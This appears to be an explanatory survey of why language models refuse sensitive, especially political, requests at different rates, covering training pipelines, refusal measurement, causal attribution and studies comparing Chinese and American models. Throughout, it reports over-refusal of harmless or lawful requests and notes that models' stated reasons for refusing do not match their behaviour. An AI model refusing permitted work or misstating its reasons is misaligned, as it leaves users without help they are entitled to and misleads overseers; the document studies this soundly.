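# Does Training Data Explain Why Language Models Handle Sensitive Topics Differently?

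## How a model learns to refuse, and what it means for data to explain a difference

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. All of them refuse some requests, but not the same ones, and refusal rates can differ greatly between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Qwen3-32B complied at least partly with 38% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B with 8%.

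These gaps matter most on sensitive topics, which are subjects where developers, laws or users disagree about whether or how a model should answer. The usual ones are politics, health, sex, religion, hate speech, weapons and hacking. A model refuses when it declines a request, with or without giving a reason. It deflects when it changes the subject, omits the key facts or answers another question without openly declining. It over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, often because the request resembles a harmful one ("How do I kill a Python process?"). A model's stance is the side it takes when it does answer, which is separate from whether it answers.

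The differences could come from a model's training text, its training method, or the instructions and blocking software that a company adds when it deploys the model. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how developers build a chatbot.

### How developers build a chatbot, and where refusals get in

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step of the training.

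The first and longest stage is pretraining. The Olmo developers started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, kept only pages in English, and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. They combined a selection of these with scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias. The final mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model. If someone types a question about picking locks, a base model may answer it or may add three more questions in the style of a web forum, because it has only learned to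 continue text.

A model can learn to refuse even at this stage. Some web pages show people declining to answer questions, and some newer pages include pasted chatbot replies. Gaps in the corpus also matter, because a model trained on few pages about a subject gives vague replies about it, which a reader may mistake for evasion.

Olmo then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 1% of this text came from example answers that the institute had prepared for post-training an earlier model, and another 5% came from an older collection of instructions and answers. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial model from the Canadian company Cohere, also lists instruction data among the model's pretraining sources. A base model may therefore already have been trained on example answers, so its refusals do not prove that it learned to refuse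 from the open web.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary chat version, drew on 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295, about 5%, came from three safety collections. Some of these are harmless questions that look dangerous, which the model should learn to answer rather than refuse. In preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. The safety collections supplied about 10% of the prompts for this step. In reinforcement learning, the last step, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. A refusal can enter at each step, as an answer to imitate, as the preferred half of a pair, or as behaviour that earns a high score.

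Cohere instead trained six specialist versions of Command A, one of them for safety, and merged their weights into a single model, then repeated the process with reinforcement learning. Cohere notes that it can rebalance the merged model without further training. Giving the safety specialist more weight in the merge could well increase refusals without any change to the training data.

Once the model is in service, the operator can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's first message. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of their questions. With the training data unchanged, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports large swings of the same kind. The effect of a system prompt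 can still depend partly on training data, though, since Cohere's training examples can themselves contain system prompts, and a model learns from such examples how far to obey them.

The operator can also install an external filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces a request or a reply. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, such a filter returned an error message for 2% of requests.

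### Ways in which training data can differ

Two models can have different data in many respects at once. The following have the clearest connection to refusal.

- Topic mix. The Olmo developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, "Politics" and "Adult Content" among them, and greatly raised the share of science and software because small test models then scored better.
- Language mix. Olmo 3 learned from web pages in English only, while Cohere built Command A for 23 languages.
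- Who wrote the text. Pages about a strike may come from the union, the employer or a newspaper, and a model trained mostly on one of them will meet mostly that account.
- What the developer filtered out. A blocklist of adult sites may also remove a page about contraception that happens to sit on one of them.
- Machine-written text. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers replaced some older example answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so that GPT-4.1's habits of refusal could come along with its prose.
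- The share of refusals among the fine-tuning examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), adding 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples made three small models much safer, but they then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.
- The wording of those refusals. One example answer may open with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", while another explains the danger and never uses a stock phrase.

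The share of refusals is the easiest of these to count, but increasing it doesn't have a consistent effect. *DataRx* (2026) found that as the share of safety examples rose, gains in safety generally came with more over-refusal, but with examples from one collection, BeaverTails, a larger share made the models less safe. The effect of refusals also depends on the harmless examples used alongside them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the same refusals produced strong over-refusal when combined with a general-purpose set of harmless examples, and much less when the harmless examples shared vocabulary with the harmful requests.

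### How researchers count refusals

A measured difference in refusal rates is only as reliable as the method used to count refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three automatic methods: searching the reply for stock phrases, running a small classifier trained for the purpose, and asking a second language model to judge. Researchers check all three against human coding as the standard.

Phrase matching takes little compute and works tolerably well on plain refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested it on replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. On the 401 replies where three human coders agreed, phrase matching matched the human label 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. But phrase lists have gaps and go out of date. An early rule in *Correct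 Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) missed replies such as "I would rather not answer this question". Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but that by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%, so a search for "I'm sorry" would miss almost all of the later refusals.

Human coders do better, but they can disagree about partial refusals. The two coders in the study by Li and colleagues agreed perfectly on whether each of 100 replies complied fully, partly or not at all, but both were co-authors and had settled their disagreements over three rounds of practice. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) set a harder test by having two graduate students from outside the team label 500 pairs of requests and replies. Agreement was 97% for refusals but only 49% for partial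 refusals. Figures for a topic that draws many partial answers will therefore be less reliable than figures for one that draws flat refusals.

A judge model can read many thousands of replies, and on clear cases it closely matches human labels. Li and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human label on 95 of 100 replies. Agreement can be lower in other languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked a judge's labels. Agreement was between 0.85 and 0.91 for most of the Indian languages but 0.56 for Telugu, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Four prompts accounted for most of the Telugu disagreements, so the problem may not apply to Telugu in general. Still, a researcher who found that a model refuses more often in Telugu would first have to rule out judge error.

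The bigger problem is that judges are given different definitions of refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do the task. This includes replies that state a refusal and then answer in full, but excludes silent changes of subject. Li and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule, judging whether the model carried out the task and ignoring what it said it would do. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a soft deflection with no real content as a refusal. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 on which refusals, deflections and non-answers all score 0. Refusal rates from these four works are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and the same prompts.

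Every method is worst at detecting deflection. A phrase list cannot detect it, because the reply contains no telltale phrase. A human coder or a judge model can notice a change of subject, but can't spot an omission without knowing what a full answer would contain, and most judges see only the request and the reply. Li and colleagues classed about 10% of non-compliant replies as implicit, meaning that the reader has to infer the refusal. Their requests were openly harmful, however, so the share may differ for questions about a government or a religion. A yes-or-no measure also cannot record the hedged, partial help that 9 of 18 models often gave on the riskiest targets in the protein questions. If one model says "I cannot discuss that protest" and another describes the architecture of the square where it took place, a phrase count records a refusal only for the first, although the user learns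 equally little from both.

### What it means for data to explain a difference

Suppose the count is sound and model A really does refuse more than model B. Training data explains the difference if the difference would have shrunk had one model been trained on the other's data, with all else the same. Data explains all of the difference if it would have vanished, and none if it would have stayed the same, even if the two corpora look very different.

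Comparing finished models is not enough to show whether training data causes them to refuse differently. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work by von Recum and colleagues, who found that the kinds of refusal in fine-tuning datasets correlate strongly with the behaviour of deployed models. We would expect this correlation if the data caused the behaviour, but a cautious developer will probably write more refusals, reward them more in reinforcement learning and add a stricter system prompt. The correlation cannot show which of these caused the behaviour.

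A retraining experiment can show that data explains a difference, because the researcher trains several models and changes only the data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. The requests stayed the same, but in one version each safe reply opened with a stock refusal before explaining the danger, and in another it gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39% of the XSTest prompts that look harmful but aren't after training on the first version, and 71% after training on the second. On one set of harmful requests, it complied with 2% after either version; on another, it complied with 2% after the first and 6% after the second. For these small models, then, the wording of 256 replies explains a 32-point gap in over-refusal, with a small loss of safety.

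Experiments like this are cheap for fine-tuning data and very expensive for pretraining data. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Swapping the pretraining data fairly would require at least one more such run. Researchers therefore work with smaller models or use data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. Influence functions are the best-known attribution method.

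Even a perfect experiment may not give a single answer to how much of the difference between two models the data explains. In an example with invented numbers, model A refuses 36% of a set of political questions and model B refuses 2%, a gap of 34 points. The models differ in both their data and their recipe, which here means everything else in training, including the size of the model, the order of the stages, the number of passes over the examples and the scoring rule. A laboratory with unlimited money trains the two missing combinations, A's data with B's recipe and B's data with A's recipe.

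| | A's data | B's data |
|---|---|---|
| A's recipe | 36% (model A) | 12% |
| B's recipe | 20% | 2% (model B) |

If we change model A's data first, refusals fall from 36% to 12%, so data accounts for 24 points and the later change of recipe for the other 10. If we change the recipe first, refusals fall from 36% to 20%, so the recipe accounts for 16 points and data for the remaining 18. Data therefore explains 71% of the gap in the first order and 53% in the second, and neither order is the correct one. The 6-point difference between the two estimates for data is an interaction, since A's data raises refusals more under A's recipe than under B's. Averaging 24 and 18 gives 21 points, but that is a convention for dividing up the interaction and doesn't remove it. If A's recipe with B's data had produced 18% refusals instead of 12%, both orders would have attributed 18 points to data.

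The order of training data can affect how a model learns to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained on the same two sets of refusals in different orders. One set covered questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer, and the other covered harmful requests. When the harmful-request set came first, the models refused harmful requests but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When it came second, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their abilities.

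Developers tune the training recipe to the data. The Olmo team, for instance, tried many learning rates and dataset sizes before settling on a final version. Swapping the data but keeping the recipe fixed may therefore produce a model that nobody would have released, and its refusal rate may partly reflect a poor fit between the recipe and the new data.

The swap test also doesn't show why the data was as it was. Suppose a company decides its chatbot should not discuss elections and pays staff to write 3,000 polite refusals. Under the swap test, the data would account for the whole effect. That is correct in one sense, but the data was only the company's means of carrying out a policy, and if those 3,000 examples had gone missing, the staff would have written more. At another company with no policy on elections, the chatbot might avoid them because a spam filter happened to delete most political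 pages, which would make the data the root cause. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour, because better data will not help in the first case until the company changes its policy.

Some developers write their policies down. According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), these documents directly shape the signals that models receive in training. But models do not always behave as the documents specify. All the OpenAI models tested in the study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under OpenAI's published specification models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The specification also requires factual accuracy. We cannot tell from the published text whether the refusals put accuracy ahead of presenting all views,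 or reflect a habit that the models learned from training examples and no clause required.

Over-refusal is often a mixture of the two. Kim and Kim's Llama model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on replies that opened with a stock refusal. The policy behind those replies concerned real harm and presumably wasn't meant to cover balloons. To trace the effect, Kim and Kim trained five more models in which the stock refusal appeared only in replies to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 requests. The "shoot" model answered 72% of 50 harmless questions about shooting (photographs, for example), against 88% for the model that had seen no stock refusals. The result for "money" was less clear. Answers to harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% in the "money" model, but they also fell to 42% in each of the other four, which had different chosen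 words.

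## Political requests: comparing models by country of origin and by the country asked about

Governments differ widely in the political speech they allow, so a model's political refusals may depend on where its developer works. They may also depend on which country the user asks about. Three studies published in 2026 measured these effects. None of them retrained a model, so their evidence about training data depends on which other causes they ruled out.

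### Chinese and American models on Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China between 2015 and 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, tested in 2023, and DeepSeek, tested in 2025), and five were American (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, although they could not obtain the full 100 from Ernie Bot.

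BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", a method that agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. Their list also included "I do not know" and "I do not have". A model might use those phrases because its pretraining corpus contained almost no text about a dissident, or because its developer trained it to avoid him. The refusal rate includes both cases without distinguishing them.

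Pan and Xu also measured how often an answer was completely inaccurate, meaning that it left out the key components of the correct answer. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American models' range of 6 to 10%. Pan and Xu left Llama out of this comparison because it sometimes replied in English. The Chinese and American models therefore overlap much more on accuracy than on refusal. Small differences are hard to interpret, however, because the automatic labels agreed with human judgement 83% of the time.

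The inaccurate answers took three forms:

- Refutation. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.
- Avoidance. Asked about internet censorship, a model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean.
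- Fabrication. A model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

These replies probably don't all have the same cause. The reply about the Great Firewall reads like a government statement, and the model could have picked up that language from official web pages or example answers written by the developer's staff. The reply about Liu Xiaobo is the kind of mistake language models make when they have little training data about a person, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse data can produce such errors. Chinese censors have spent years deleting material about dissidents, so a gap in the training data is at least as plausible here as a deliberate restriction.

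### What Chinese rules require of training data and refusals

Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause of the gap. The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through APIs, and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 4 prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

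The Interim Measures also regulate training data directly. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources and to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it and correct the problem through measures such as further training. During an inspection, providers must explain where their training data came from and what rules their annotators followed.

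A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these duties into numbers. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. For training data, it requires developers to do the following:

- Sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source. The developer then repeats the check on the data it has collected.
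- Filter all training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. In an assessment, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items must pass a manual check.
- Combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. Foreign data here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
- Have at least one reviewer approve every annotated example intended to make the model's answers safer.

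"Illegal and unhealthy" information covers 29 kinds of risk, from separatism and harm to the national image to age discrimination and copyright infringement. The 5% limit applies to whole sources, so it can remove much more than the offending pages. If an assessor treated criticism of the Communist Party as harm to the national image, a newspaper with such criticism on 6% of its pages would be excluded from the corpus, including its articles on unrelated subjects.

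The standard also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer everything else. Developers keep two banks of at least 500 test questions each. The questions to refuse cover 17 risks, including subversion and separatism. The questions to answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, geography, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Assessors try at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit should discourage refusals like one that Pan and Xu found, in which DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

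A model that complies with the standard must answer many questions about Chinese politics, and in a separate test, at least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. It could meet both requirements by answering but leaving out the sensitive facts, which a count of refusals would miss. The 90% requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any other software processes it, so an external filter alone would not be enough. A developer whose model falls short would have to change the model itself, most likely by training it on different data.

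The catalogue entry for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. The American research centre that translated it, CSET at Georgetown University, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts. But the standard's introduction describes it as supporting the registration process, which is compulsory for services that could influence public opinion. Another 48 services completed that process in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The regulator also began a four-month campaign in April 2026 that included checks on the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Newer rules on AI companions,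 in force since July 2026, supplement this framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

The 2025 standard can't explain the behaviour of models that Pan and Xu tested in 2023. But it shows that the regulator acts partly through training data, so regulation and training data are not competing explanations. Pan and Xu cite the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, while other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content.

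### Can training data account for the gap?

Pan and Xu consider whether Chinese models refuse more often only because they learned from different text. Decades of censorship have removed information about protests from the Chinese web, and government positions appear in widely used corpora. They conclude that training data cannot be the full explanation and offer three pieces of evidence, each of which depends on an assumption about how training data would affect a model.

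Pan and Xu asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in both Chinese and English. They reason that if censored Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese. The models did, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

This assumes that Chinese text affects a model mainly when it answers in Chinese. But a multilingual model uses the same weights for every language, and some of what it learns in one language carries over to others. If a developer fine-tunes a model on Chinese examples that decline to discuss a protest, the model may decline in English too. The developer may also have filtered the English part of the corpus, as the current standard requires. Either way, training data would produce the pattern Pan and Xu found, more refusals in both languages. Their result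 is better evidence against the narrower explanation that Chinese models refuse more only because they were trained on more Chinese web pages, and even then only if little carries over between languages.

Thirty of the 145 questions covered less sensitive topics, such as regulations, historical events and top leaders, and left out dissidents and repression. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than they refused the full set, and their answers were about as long as the American models' answers. This is good evidence against the explanation that the Chinese models were simply technically weaker or reluctant to discuss any politics.

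This is weaker evidence against training data, because of how Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions. They used their own judgement, then searched for each topic on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to confirm that information about it was available, so these are topics that the Chinese web covers. A model would answer them well and do badly on the others if it was trained on censored text, or if its developer had deliberately restricted the others. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need topics that Chinese censors suppress but the developer's corpus covers well. Finding such topics requires access to corpora that most companies keep secret.

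Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before China's rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect. It refused 10% of the questions, while the Chinese models released afterwards refused between 32% and 60%. The refusal rates of American models barely changed over the same period.

Pan and Xu call this only suggestive and note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower rate. The comparison rests on one model and assumes that the rules had no effect until the day they came into force. But the government had published a draft in April 2023 that already required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). ChatGLM's developers may have anticipated the rules, and Chinese internet companies had censorship duties long before the draft. Even if the rules caused the later increase, we would not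 know whether companies filtered the corpus, wrote more refusals for fine-tuning or installed blocking software.

Pan and Xu also define training data more narrowly than the swap test does. They mainly mean text that reflects Chinese society and past censorship, and they contrast it with restrictions that companies impose on purpose. But a company can impose a restriction through example refusals, which count as data under the swap test. Pan and Xu's results are therefore compatible with training data explaining almost all of the gap, as long as it includes the examples used in post-training. They mention in a note that social context and government influence can also affect the human feedback used at that stage.

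The study does establish a large difference in behaviour on Chinese politics, at least among these nine models. Pan and Xu state that it is observational and does not show that regulation caused the difference. Comparing versions of one pretrained model would rule out many of the other possible causes. This comparison is possible because DeepSeek has released a version of Meta's Llama that it fine-tuned on its own examples.

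### Does a developer's country predict political refusals in general?

A model that refuses many questions about Chinese politics might be cautious about politics everywhere, or about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by comparing four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) with four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6).

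Each model received 58 harmful political requests in English, such as requests for help rigging an election or planning a military coup. Each also received 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as computer intrusion and harassment. If Chinese models were especially cautious about politics, they should differ more from the other models on the political requests than on the non-political ones.

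The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger on political requests than on non-political ones, but the result is weak. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a difference of 24.1 points. On the non-political requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%, a difference of 5.7 points.

Liu and colleagues used a randomisation test to check whether chance could produce a gap this large. They calculated the extra political gap for each of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese". About 17 of the 70 labellings gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243), so a gap of this size or larger would turn up about a quarter of the time if the developer's country made no difference.

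The gap also depends on two permissive American models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which refused 20.7% and 60.3% of the political requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also American, refused 89.7% and 87.9%, within the Chinese models' range of 79.3% to 96.6%. The extra gap is 16.8 points without GPT-4o and -0.9 points without both permissive models, so with this few models the result depends on which ones are included.

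Another problem is that the Chinese models refused every non-political request. Refusal rates cannot exceed 100%, so if these models are also more cautious than American models outside politics, this test could not measure the full difference. That would make the extra political gap look larger than it is.

This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu's findings, because they asked factual questions about China, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with authoritarian abuses in general. On those requests for help, some American models are as strict as the Chinese ones. Whether a model's developer is Chinese seems to predict refusals about China much better than refusals about politics as a whole.

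### Changing only the country named

Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they changed only the place named in each request. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pensions, voter identification and online speech. All came from an "ordinary citizen" and concerned lawful, non-violent activity. In one request, the user asks for help organising a peaceful protest about the government's rules on registering the press. One version names Xi'an and Suzhou and the Chinese government, another names Tokyo and Osaka and the Japanese government, and a third names two fictional towns.

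The table gives the percentage of requests that each group of models refused in English. The last row covers two small models whose weights anyone can download, the American Llama-3.1-8B and the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B.

| Models | China | Another real country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

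For the four Chinese models, naming China instead of another real country raised refusals by about 62 percentage points, ranging from 38 for Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. Two AI reviewers labelled the replies, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 found nearly the same gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for other countries.

Comparing one model's responses about different countries gives stronger evidence than comparing models, because each model serves as its own control. The model's size, general caution and training method are the same whether the user names Suzhou or Osaka, so none of these alone can explain the gap.

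The experiment also makes it unlikely that these models refused because their training data contained too little about a subject. They helped with most of the requests about fictional towns, for which the data can have contained no local information. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi recognised 95.2% of the less sensitive political requests as involving no mobilisation, yet in the main experiment they refused about a fifth of the requests they had classified this way. An inability to tell the requests apart therefore doesn't explain those refusals.

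The training data could still explain the refusals in other ways. The fine-tuning examples may have included refusals that mention China, or the pretraining corpus may have contained many accounts of people getting into trouble for protesting there. The American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, although their developers have no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government from criticism. Nearly all of these refusals involved organising people. Across all places, the American models refused 15.0% of requests to organise something and only 0.5% of requests to write something. This pattern would fit a concern for the user's safety, learned from news reports about arrests or from safety training. If the same influence affects Chinese models equally, it would account for about 23 of their 62 points and leave about 39 that are specific to Chinese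 developers. This estimate is rough because nobody has shown that the influence is equally strong in both groups.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to write an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%), and the difference persisted when the user supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The resemblance is suggestive, but the gap varied greatly between companies. It was 49 percentage points for Doubao and 42 for Qwen, while DeepSeek refused requests to organise slightly less often than requests to write. A single rule applied in the same way by every developer would not produce that pattern, but differences in fine-tuning examples or blocking software might.

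When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, naming China raised the Chinese models' refusals by 18.4 points, compared with 62 in English (the comparison by origin also gave 18.4 points, by coincidence). This bears on Pan and Xu's comparison between languages, because if Chinese text affected models mainly through Chinese-language requests, we would expect the gap to be larger in Chinese. The gap was smaller partly because more of the replies in Chinese gave hedged or partial help instead of refusing. Such replies made up about 2% of political replies in English and more than a fifth in Chinese, and they were especially common when the request concerned China. Counting them as failures to help raises the gap in Chinese to 32.3 points, still about half the English figure. The labels for the replies in Chinese are preliminary, so the exact figures may change.

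Liu and colleagues do not claim to know how the restrictions got into the models. They counted a block by the provider's platform as a refusal, so some of the 62 points may come from software outside the model. The two small open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's filters, also refused more requests about China, by 14.6 points. This suggests that training can build at least part of the effect into a model's weights.

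### Criticising leaders in restrictive and permissive countries

Models also treat some countries other than China differently. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares requests about five "restrictive" countries, which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), with requests about five "permissive" places, which do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

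For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. It asked every model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, for three opinions, and for two pieces of writing that justified or joked about violence. It repeated each request five times and received 13,524 replies. It sent all requests in English from an internet address in Australia.

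The Board switched off the optional content filters that the cloud providers, Google and Microsoft, place around the models. It also gave every model the same short system prompt. External filters and differing instructions are therefore less likely to explain the results than in the other two studies, so the results are better evidence about the trained models.

Reviewers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the Board used these labels to build an automatic classifier for each type of request. On 390 new replies, the classifiers agreed with the reviewers 97% of the time. The Board counted as refusals any flyers or poems that praised their target or stayed neutral, so its refusal figures include some deflections.

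On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covered only ten places. Refusal rates also differed widely by model, as these figures for eight of the ten models show.

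| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The developer's country does not predict these results well. Two American models, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, have gaps about as large as those of the two DeepSeek models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a larger one. The two Google models differ considerably, at 0% and 30%. Google does not publish its training data, but two models of the same generation from one company probably share much of their pretraining text. If they do, the difference more likely arose in post-training.

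DeepSeek's models did stand out in their stance. When they gave a yes-or-no opinion about Chinese leaders or institutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable in all 60 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to Turkey's government only 2% of the time, so this wasn't a general friendliness towards restrictive governments. Counting only refusals would have missed the difference between DeepSeek and the American models.

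The country's legal status mattered only for some kinds of request. When the country was restrictive, the models were less willing to write criticism for the user, especially a flyer for a protest. But they did not avoid restrictive countries as a subject, since they refused 41% of requests for an opinion and more than 90% of requests involving violence whether or not the country was restrictive.

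Refusals also did not follow local law closely. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested about Turkey's president, although Turkey punishes criticism of him. A rule to follow local law would produce neither result. The Taiwan result might come from associations learned from text, because much of what people write about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China, or from a developer's decision to be careful about that dispute.

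The Board warns that models' explanations for refusing are not reliable accounts of why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to criticise Saudi Arabia's crown prince "or any other specific political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned laws against insulting the monarchy when it declined to write a flyer about the King of Thailand. Its reply shows that it had learned about the Thai law, presumably from its training text, but not that this knowledge caused the refusal.

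The amount of available text could also matter. English-language websites contain a lot of satire about American presidents and probably very little about the King of Cambodia, so a model has many more examples of the first kind to imitate. The Board was aware of this problem and asked about offices and institutions as well as named people, but did not analyse the types of target separately. Its results therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity and how much from caution.

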